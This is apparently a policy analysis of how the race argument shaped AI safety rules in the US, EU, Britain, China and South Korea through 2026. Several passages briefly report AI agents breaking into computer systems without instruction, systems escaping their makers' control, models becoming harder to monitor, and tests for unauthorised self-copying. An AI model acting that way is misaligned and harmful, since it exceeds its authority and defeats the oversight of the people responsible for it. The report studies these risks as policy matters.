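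Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the current floor on state regulation "into a federal ceiling". This is the strongest argument against the trade, because the three state laws were meant as a beginning and state legislators have found it much easier to pass new ones than Congress has. Bullock thinks the draft contains the best federal framework published so far, but that Congress shouldn't pass it with such broad preemption.

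### The bills aimed at catastrophic risk

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the safety provisions and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the requirements increase with the size of the developer, and the largest must undergo audits and report incidents to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The sponsors also narrowed the preemption clause, which won over some critics. A statement republished by Capitol Releases calls the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date". Obernolte again promised that America would remain the global leader. Another statement released with the bill used race language without reference to a foreign rival, describing "a race against the clock" to act before the next major incident.

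In September, senators Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would have brought back the central idea of SB 1047 and let federal officials enforce it before a model's release. It would also have overridden state AI laws.

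On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a split over how far the bill should go. One dispute was about who would run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

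The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. Hawley had also proposed in 2025 to cut American AI development off from China, so his position is hard to reconcile with the theory that hostility to China makes politicians oppose safety rules.

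| Proposal | Main controls on developers | Effect on state laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Published frameworks, incident reports, audits every six months | Three-year block on laws about model development | Never formally introduced; the FRONTIER Act replaced its safety provisions |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Similar duties, scaled to the developer's size | Narrower block | Introduced in the House; not law |
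| Senate draft (September) | Duty of care; government power to block a release | Override of state laws | Talks stalled in September; not law |

### What the race argument achieved

The evidence that the race argument stopped SB 1047 is weak. Opponents used it, but the governor gave other reasons for vetoing the bill. The argument may have helped weaken later bills, but so did complaints about cost, which better explain what was removed. Legislators removed the duties that were most expensive or most likely to delay a product, and kept those that companies had largely accepted. Competition with China gives no particular reason to remove whistleblower protection from New York's bill, since that protection wouldn't slow a developer down.

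The competitive argument has had a clearer role in the campaign for one national standard. Supporters of the campaign at first demanded only preemption. By June 2026 they were offering audits in return, and by September some were discussing a power to block models. Controls on catastrophic risk had become a condition of preemption, and the sponsors of the House bills presented the whole package as a way to keep America in the lead.

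The incidents of 2026 are a better explanation than talk of leadership for why preemption came to require larger concessions, since politicians talked about leadership throughout. Trahan joined Obernolte after Mythos, and in September *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described the new cooperation after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control had alarmed Congress. The Senate's voting rules also mattered. Republicans could have passed the moratorium in a budget bill with a simple majority, but an ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes and therefore some Democrats. Republicans would have had to offer Democrats something even without Mythos, though perhaps child safety or privacy rules instead of audits of frontier developers.

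The case for a national standard does not depend on rivalry with China, since companies would want one set of rules instead of 50 even if every competitor were American. One part of the June draft does depend more on rivalry, but it adds a form of testing. The testing centre would assess competitors' AI systems as well as American ones, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

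It is less clear whether the race argument is now preventing a federal law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation in September, and he has often cited the lead over China as a reason. But the senators were stuck on how far to go and who should run the tests, and the approaching election left them little time to decide.

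Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, when every bill that hasn't passed expires. Many Democrats dislike preemption, and the party's House AI commission said in the summer that the Great American AI Act "does not meet the enormity of the moment". They may therefore write stronger controls and offer less preemption in return. But they will still need Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto, so preemption will probably remain part of the bargain.

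## What the AI summits and US–China meetings agreed

Governments also tried to agree on AI safety with one another. They held four large summits between November 2023 and February 2026, each of which ended with a declaration. The first declaration warned of catastrophic harm, while the fourth was mostly about spreading AI's benefits. The race between the United States and China may not explain this change, since the four declarations contain almost no race language and the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents.

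### Four declarations

| | Bletchley Park (Nov 2023) | Seoul (May 2024) | Paris (Feb 2025) | New Delhi (Feb 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Title** | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI, followed by a ministers' statement | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |
| **Signatories** | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers from 27 countries and the EU. China signed neither text | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the United States or Britain | 88 countries and organisations at first, including the United States, Britain and China |
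| **Severe or catastrophic risk** | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Ministers named "severe risks", including help with chemical or biological weapons and evasion of human oversight | No mention of catastrophe; praise for the earlier summits' work on safety | No mention of catastrophe; security and trust as conditions for wide use |
| **Growth, access and competitiveness** | A "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation | Innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety | Wider access, jobs, and "avoiding market concentration" | Access to computing and skills; economic growth |
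| **Commitment that can be checked** | To meet again in 2024 | To develop proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit | To launch a platform for public-interest AI | A voluntary charter and shared platforms, with no duties on developers |

None of these texts is binding. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, criticised the summits as "pageantry" and noted that neither Bletchley nor Seoul produced a binding agreement to pause risky development. The earlier summits had therefore created no controls for the later ones to repeal. The clearest loss was the ministers' plan for thresholds to define which levels of risk governments would treat as severe. The Paris statement contains no thresholds.

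### What companies promised in Seoul

The most specific promises came from companies. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them.

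A threshold usually describes an ability, such as guiding someone with little training through making a biological weapon. The company tests its models for that ability and adds safeguards to any model that has it or comes close. The signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold.

By March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks, according to the research group METR. Musk's company xAI had published only a draft and later missed its own deadline for replacing it. METR's list did not include Mistral, IBM, Samsung or any of the three Chinese signatories.

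The frameworks changed what some companies did. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had passed a threshold for help with weapons. But each company writes its own thresholds, decides whether a model has reached them and can change them later.

OpenAI and Anthropic both cited competition when they rewrote their safety frameworks, which makes these changes among the clearest cases of competition weakening a control on catastrophic risk. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training models if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Both companies were worried about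 other developers in general, not China in particular.

California and New York have since passed laws requiring large developers to publish a framework. Neither state sets its own threshold, so the companies still decide what they would refuse to release.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign in Paris

Britain said the Paris statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Its stated objection was therefore that the statement gave too little attention to danger. This may not be the whole explanation, since British ministers also wanted good relations with the new American administration and investment from American technology companies.

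The White House didn't publish a detailed explanation, so the best guide is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

He complained that regulation would slow down the people who build AI. He also suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from smaller competitors, and he accused foreign governments of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. These last two complaints would make sense without a race against China. He warned his audience against buying cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian countries. He conceded that some safety concerns would remain, but the protections he promised were mainly against adversaries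 stealing or misusing American technology.

Seeing AI as a race probably wasn't the only reason for the refusal. The statement's title included the words "inclusive and sustainable", and the Trump administration was then ending federal programmes on diversity and climate.

A year later the United States did sign the New Delhi declaration, although Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the delegation, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". Signing was compatible with that position because the declaration is voluntary and mostly about access to AI. A country that wants to sell chips and models abroad has good reason to support wider access, and Kratsios used the summit to promote American exports.

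### Whether rivalry explains the change in language

Csernatoni complained in October 2024, a month before Trump won the election, that the French organisers had played down safety in favour of economic growth. This timing is evidence against the view that Trump's race language alone pushed catastrophic risk off the agenda. Competition may still have influenced the organisers, as President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to announce 109 billion euros of investment in AI in France. But competing to attract data centres is different from racing China to build the most capable model.

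The later summits also had more participants and wider aims. A government whose country has no frontier developer and few data centres may reasonably care more about access to AI than about how American companies test it. Having more governments approve a text also means that more of them can object to its wording.

This explanation has a weakness, though. India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, which described severe risks in more detail than the Bletchley declaration had. Countries without frontier developers were evidently willing to endorse such language when it was proposed. A wider agenda would also explain why risk took up a smaller share of each text better than it explains why the texts stopped mentioning catastrophe altogether.

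The choice of host probably shaped the summit declarations more than US–China rivalry did. Britain called its meeting a safety summit, France held an "action" summit and India an "impact" summit, and each host drafted a declaration to match. If Britain had hosted all four summits, the declarations might have kept their language about risk for longer, even with the same rivalry.

At Bletchley, governments commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, and full editions came out before Paris and New Delhi. The report covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Delegates in New Delhi therefore had a much better account of catastrophic risk than delegates at Bletchley, but the New Delhi declaration didn't mention such risk.

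The report recommends no policies, however, so a government can welcome it without doing anything. The United States backed the first edition but, according to *TIME*, declined to back the second. This is better evidence of a change in American policy than the wording of the New Delhi declaration, which 87 other signatories also had to accept.

### Washington, September 2026

The United States and China made more progress in their AI talks in September 2026 than in the spring. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). By the time Xi came to Washington, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents had broken into computer systems without being told to.

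On 24 September, hours before the talks, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" Xi seemed to disagree, saying in public remarks that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to ensure that AI "is always under human control" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026).

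The two leaders sound closer in the Chinese foreign ministry's account of their private talks. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes passages from it in which Xi says that the countries "may have competition, but they may cooperate even more". Trump says that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning, so these remarks come only from the Chinese side.

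The two governments then announced two measures in almost identical terms, according to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in or by November, and agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House added that both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese announcement called it AI throughout.

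Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

If an American company lost control of AI agents and they broke into a Chinese power company's computers, an early warning could stop Chinese officials from mistaking the intrusion for an attack by the US government and help engineers limit the damage. But the warning would also reveal to a rival what the model can do and how badly its developer controls it. Each government therefore has a reason to report late and leave things out, and it can do so without breaking its word as long as "incident" is undefined.

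The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two countries also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries, which might be as useful as the AI channel in an incident like the one at the power company.

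American officials quickly set limits on the new dialogue. Kratsios wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 29 September Trump went further and said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. He said the United States was ahead of every other country and added, "I want to keep it that way" (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). He had given nearly the same reason in May for not signing his order on frontier models.

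### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi repeated his September call for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. He had also argued for shared international rules in July, as part of China's wider proposals for governing AI.

Trump's position is harder to pin down, because he seems to have said different things to different audiences that day:

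- **To the APEC meeting,** he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but said that its harmful elements needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).
- **To NBC,** he said that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition" of minimum, as reported by BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).
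- **To Fox News,** he said that both leaders backed safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) attributes this to a Reuters report.
- **To Xi,** he called for cooperation on super intelligence, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, which did not describe any specific mechanism.

These statements don't necessarily contradict one another. Trump could oppose a global regulator and still accept a few rules the two governments chose for themselves. According to News Made Clear, he also promised not to veto reasonable safeguards from Congress, but opposed any he thought would wipe out trillions of dollars. He defined neither "reasonable" nor "minimum", so it is unclear which rules he would accept.

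The Fox interview is harder to reconcile with what he said on 29 September. He may have changed his mind in seven weeks, or he may have wanted to sound friendly after meeting Xi. Until the two governments publish some rules, the interview is weak evidence that American policy has changed.

In a television interview the next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend an understanding from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the new agreement would work. Compliance would be hard to check, because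 an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer thought about an AI system's recommendation or just approved it.

### What rivalry ruled out

Rivalry did not prevent every agreement. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, but the leaders still discussed guardrails. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead but that human control of major military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

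He could say this because nothing the two countries agreed to would weaken either one's position. They can talk, use a hotline and keep humans in charge of their weapons without delaying any models. A joint limit on training would weaken their positions, as would letting foreign inspectors into laboratories. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition. "That makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together," she said.

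Rivalry seems to have limited the form of agreement more than it prevented agreement, and even this may overstate its effect. The Bletchley signatories presented AI as a shared danger and still agreed to nothing binding. The Trump administration has also rejected global governance at meetings where most of the other governments were friendly, and it asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. An administration that refuses binding rules with its allies would probably refuse them with China even if the two countries weren't racing. The best evidence that the race matters is Trump's statement in September that working with Xi would endanger the American lead.

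For comparison, the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, during the cold war arms race and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Less than two months later they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, largely because the two countries could not agree on inspections. Each could detect most of the banned tests from a distance, so neither had to trust the other to comply.

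Checking a limit on AI training would be more like checking for underground nuclear tests, because a rival can see a large data centre from a satellite but not what the chips inside are doing. If Trump and Xi want to go beyond a hotline, they will need a way to verify what happens in those buildings, and nothing they agreed in Washington or Shenzhen provides one. They are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

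## How the European Union, Britain, China and South Korea wrote competition into their rules

Many of the governments at those summits were also writing AI rules at home, and they too described AI as a contest. In 2017 the Chinese government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. The European Commission wrote in 2020 that a race for global leadership was under way, and Prime Minister Keir Starmer said in January 2025 that Britain had to "win the global race". South Korea's legislators listed national competitiveness among the purposes of their AI law.

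The rules have little in common. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to assess catastrophic risks, and it can take a model off the market. South Korea imposes similar duties, but hardly any model is large enough for them to apply. China requires tests before release, mainly for political content. The British government has a large team that tests models, but no law makes developers cooperate with it.

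### How the EU promoted its AI Act

EU officials expected a strict law to help make the industry competitive, so they saw little conflict between the two. *What is the point of AI made in Europe* (Mügge, 2024) found the phrase "AI made in Europe" throughout the Commission's 2018 and 2021 strategy documents. Under those strategies, governments and European companies would work together to catch up with the United States and China.

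Paul (2024), in *European artificial intelligence “trusted throughout the world”*, used documents and expert interviews to work out what regulation added to this strategy. The Commission proposed to ban a few uses of AI and tightly control "high-risk" ones. Paul concludes that sorting AI by risk helped the Commission create a trademark for European AI, since strict rules can help sell a product. A single law would also spare companies from complying with 27 national ones.

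When the Council, which represents national governments, approved the AI Act in 2024, it announced that the law "can set a global standard", in a statement that Crum quotes. On its web page *AI Act*, the European Commission still describes the law as putting Europe in a position "to play a leading role globally". Both statements reflect the lawmaking contest, combined with some hope of selling more products.

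Mügge thinks competitive framing pushed some things out of the EU's AI Act, but safety testing isn't among his examples. The European Parliament had proposed amendments that mentioned environmental damage and help for people who lose out from digital change. Little of this survived in the final Act, and what did was vague. This is weak evidence that competitive framing was the cause, because Parliament has to bargain with 27 governments and drops many amendments along the way.

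### The duties on systemic risk

The Act's controls on catastrophic risk were a late addition. The Commission's 2021 draft had no special rules for general-purpose models, and legislators were still negotiating when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A year later France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The three governments worried that binding rules would hold back young European companies such as France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha.

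The EU's three largest economies opposed binding controls on frontier models on competitive grounds, but they mostly lost. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on binding duties for all general-purpose models and heavier duties for those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also add models below that threshold.

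A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model reaches the threshold, or after learning that it will. It must then:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it could cause in the EU;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and cyberattack.

A code of practice published in July 2025 names four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but they must then show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

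A developer can release a model without the Commission's permission. The developer assesses the model and submits the results, and officials can intervene afterwards. This arrangement is weaker than the licence that some American officials considered in the spring of 2026, but much stronger than anything in American federal law.

### The turn to competitiveness

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report for the Commission on why Europe was falling behind economically. Among the causes he named were low investment, a fragmented market and heavy regulation that held back technology companies. That November EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement republished by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

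At the Paris summit in February 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the AI race was "far from over". The same week, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Its AI Continent Action Plan, published in April, was mostly industrial policy, including up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act. It presented simplifying the rules as a way to strengthen competitiveness and "lighten the regulatory burdens on people, businesses and administrations".

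Csernatoni (2025) had already warned that the deregulatory shift could damage the EU's credibility as a norm-setter. That credibility was perhaps less valuable than it had been, because *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) finds the Brussels effect weaker for AI than for online shopping and social media.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council approved it on 29 June. The law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun.

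| Part of the AI Act | What the Omnibus did |
|---|---|
| High-risk systems sold on their own, such as hiring tools | Delayed the duties from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products, such as medical devices | Delayed the duties from August 2027 to August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Gave systems already on sale until December 2026, four more months |
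| National "sandboxes", where companies try out AI under supervision | Delayed the deadline for setting them up to August 2027 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Told companies to support it, without having to guarantee any level |
| AI in machinery | Took it out of the Act's direct reach; the Commission must add requirements to machinery law instead |
| Sexual deepfakes of real people and child sexual abuse material | Banned AI systems that make them, with some limits, from December 2026 |
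| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Left the threshold and the developers' duties alone |

The extra 16 months could free some products from the requirements for as long as people use them, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 won't have to meet the requirements unless it later changes the design significantly. Tools meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

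The legislators' amendments change Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them, including all those on systemic risk. The change to Article 56 slightly affects frontier models because it removes the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act. According to the preamble, the codes have limited legal effect. The duties in the Act still bind every developer above the threshold, including those that refuse to sign the code.

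The Omnibus also strengthened the EU's central regulator, the Commission's AI Office. The office now supervises most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained its model. The office can order access to these systems, inspect a company's premises in the EU, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover on a company that won't cooperate.

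Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister, called the Council's approval "another decisive step towards a more competitive European Union". The preamble gives a more practical reason for the delays: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would check compliance. Both reasons are probably genuine. Companies can hardly follow unfinished standards, so some delay was likely even without concerns about competitiveness. Companies also no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, a change that late standards don't explain.

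### Whether the EU enforces what it kept

The duties on systemic risk had applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't investigate or fine developers until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now demand information, get access to a model to test it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Officials say their first choice is still a "technical compliance dialogue" with the developer.

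The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

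The Commission may have too few staff to check the answers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the research group Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups told EU leaders in an open letter that the strictest duties depend on what developers report about themselves, such as how much computing power they used. Enforcement could weaken without any change in the text, as with American pollution rules.

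In the same year that the EU used competition to justify looser rules for machinery, it also used competition to justify stricter rules for frontier models. EU officials warn that fierce competition is pushing powerful models onto the market without enough safety testing, and they want a global agreement for that reason, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises.

### Britain's renamed institute and missing bill

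Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute almost four months before the United States renamed its own. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the British institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said the change would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy".

The institute dropped its focus on bias and freedom of speech but still covered chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Kyle also added a team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the creation of child sexual abuse images. He exaggerated when he said the institute's work "won't change", but it changed less than critics of the new name had feared.

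The institute also kept working on loss of control. In April 2025 it published tests for whether a model could copy itself onto other computers without permission, and in July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. This counts against the idea that security language makes governments drop loss of control first. In the United States, the testing centre dropped autonomy from its stated focus the same year. The difference may be due more to the institute's staff than to its name, since many of the British researchers had joined specifically to work on such risks.

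In its 2024 manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After it won the election, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". By the end of 2025, the government had introduced no such bill. The institute therefore depended on agreements with developers, who could refuse to give it access to a model or ignore its findings.

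British newspapers reported in early 2025 that ministers were holding the bill back to avoid clashing with the new Trump administration or making Britain less attractive to AI companies. A dispute over training models on copyrighted work without permission then delayed it further, because ministers wanted to deal with copyright and safety together. That September, American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain.

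This looks like ordinary regulatory competition. Ministers were afraid of losing data centres to France, or Washington's goodwill, not that a testing law would let China overtake Britain. Starmer's talk of a global race made the delay easier to defend, but Britain is a small country that depends on American companies, so it had reason to hesitate whatever he said.

### What China tests for

China has more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes the 2023 rules on generative AI as the most important. They require companies to register a model and test it extensively before releasing it to the public. At first, some companies waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses of AI.

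The main purpose of these rules is censorship. A company must ask its model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, ranging from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, and at least 90 percent of the answers have to be "correct". It must also screen its training data. A 2024 technical standard requires the company to check that the model doesn't refuse too many harmless questions, so it can't pass by making the model refuse everything.

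The pass mark for China's compulsory pre-release tests suggests that they are meant to limit political criticism rather than catastrophic risk. A model can get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and still pass. That may be good enough for a government that wants to keep most political criticism off the internet, but it would be a very poor standard for biological weapons, because an attacker can keep asking until the model gives a useful answer. The rules also exempt models that a company uses only internally, although a developer can lose control of a model before release.

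Later regulations have mostly dealt with other issues. Sheehan lists labels for AI-generated content, psychological harm to users and job losses caused by AI. Catastrophic risks appear mainly in non-binding documents. The 2024 standard advised developers to pay attention to whether models could deceive people, copy themselves, or help to make biological and chemical weapons, but it set no pass marks for those abilities. An official AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 and revised a year later, discusses weapons and loss of control at greater length but is also voluntary.

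China could turn this advice into binding controls more easily than most countries. Companies already have to register and test their models, and according to Sheehan, regulators often leave the details to technical standards, which they can revise. To make developers test whether their models would help someone with weapons, officials might only need to add a new set of questions and a much higher pass mark. Tests for loss of control would be harder to design, since a question-and-answer exam can't show what a model does when it works on its own for hours.

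Chinese officials clearly wanted a strong AI industry when they wrote these rules. After companies objected to an April 2023 draft, officials relaxed some of its demands and added the exemption for internal use. But they kept the political tests, even though these slowed companies down while China's best models were well behind American ones. The Communist Party evidently cared more about controlling information than about releasing chatbots quickly. A government can therefore believe it is competing and still accept delays to protect something it values more.

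### China's bid for influence over international rules

When they address other countries, China's leaders describe AI as a race less often than American leaders do. *AI's Great Power Paradox*, by Emmie Hine, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, compares the AI plans the two governments released within days of each other in July 2025. The American plan presents AI as a race, although Hine counts only three substantive references to China in it. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan calls for international cooperation, help for developing countries, a safety framework and a governance system built through the United Nations.

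The same week, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. A country that hosts such a body and trains other governments' officials can gain a lot of influence over the rules they adopt. Hine thinks the cooperative language reflects both sincere belief and diplomatic strategy. She believes China was challenging the United States to either take part in global governance or look obstructionist.

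The Chinese plan is a way of competing over rules, but it avoids words like "race" and "dominance", so a search of official texts for those words would miss it. It is also fairly vague on safety. Hine finds fewer specifics in it than in the American plan, and it places no duties on developers. Its cooperative tone therefore didn't produce firmer controls on catastrophic risk than Trump's talk of dominance did.

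### South Korea's combined law

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Its stated purposes, in Article 1, are to protect people's rights and dignity, improve their lives and strengthen national competitiveness. One chapter offers support for data centres, training data, start-ups and skilled workers. Another requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with AI, label some AI-generated content, and take extra care with "high-impact" systems in fields such as health and hiring.

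To limit catastrophic risk, the act also requires developers of very large systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science minister. These duties resemble the EU's on systemic risk, but a government decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The duties apply only if the system also uses the most advanced technology and poses a wide and serious risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the act took effect, officials said no existing model met all these conditions.

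The higher threshold covers fewer models than the EU's, and the extra conditions exclude still more. The duty therefore has little practical effect for now, but it may matter more in future because the government can lower the threshold by changing the decree.

The penalties are small too. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. A developer that breaks the safety duty can be fined only if it disobeys an order to fix the violation. Under the EU's Act, a company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, 30,000 times as much. Even so, the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

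South Korea wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers, and in 2025 it chose five teams of companies to build national models with public support. None was anywhere near the duty's threshold of 10^26 operations. Officials could therefore adopt a duty much like the EU's while placing almost no burden on the companies they were trying to help. Like the EU, South Korea exempts AI used only for defence or national security, where rivalry with other countries matters most.

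### What besides language explains the differences

| | Competitive aim | Controls on catastrophic risk | Who examines a model before release | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | Trusted products, a global standard and, later, fewer burdens on business | Binding duties, generally above 10^25 operations | The developer, which reports to the Commission | Recall of the model; fines of up to 3 percent of turnover |
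| **Britain** | Growth and foreign investment | None in law by the end of 2025 | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | None |
| **China** | World leadership by 2030 and influence over international rules | Mostly voluntary standards | The developer and regulators, mainly for political content | Keeping a service off the market |
| **South Korea** | A place among the top three AI powers | Binding duties above 10^26 operations, with further conditions | The developer | An order to comply, then a fine of up to 30 million won |

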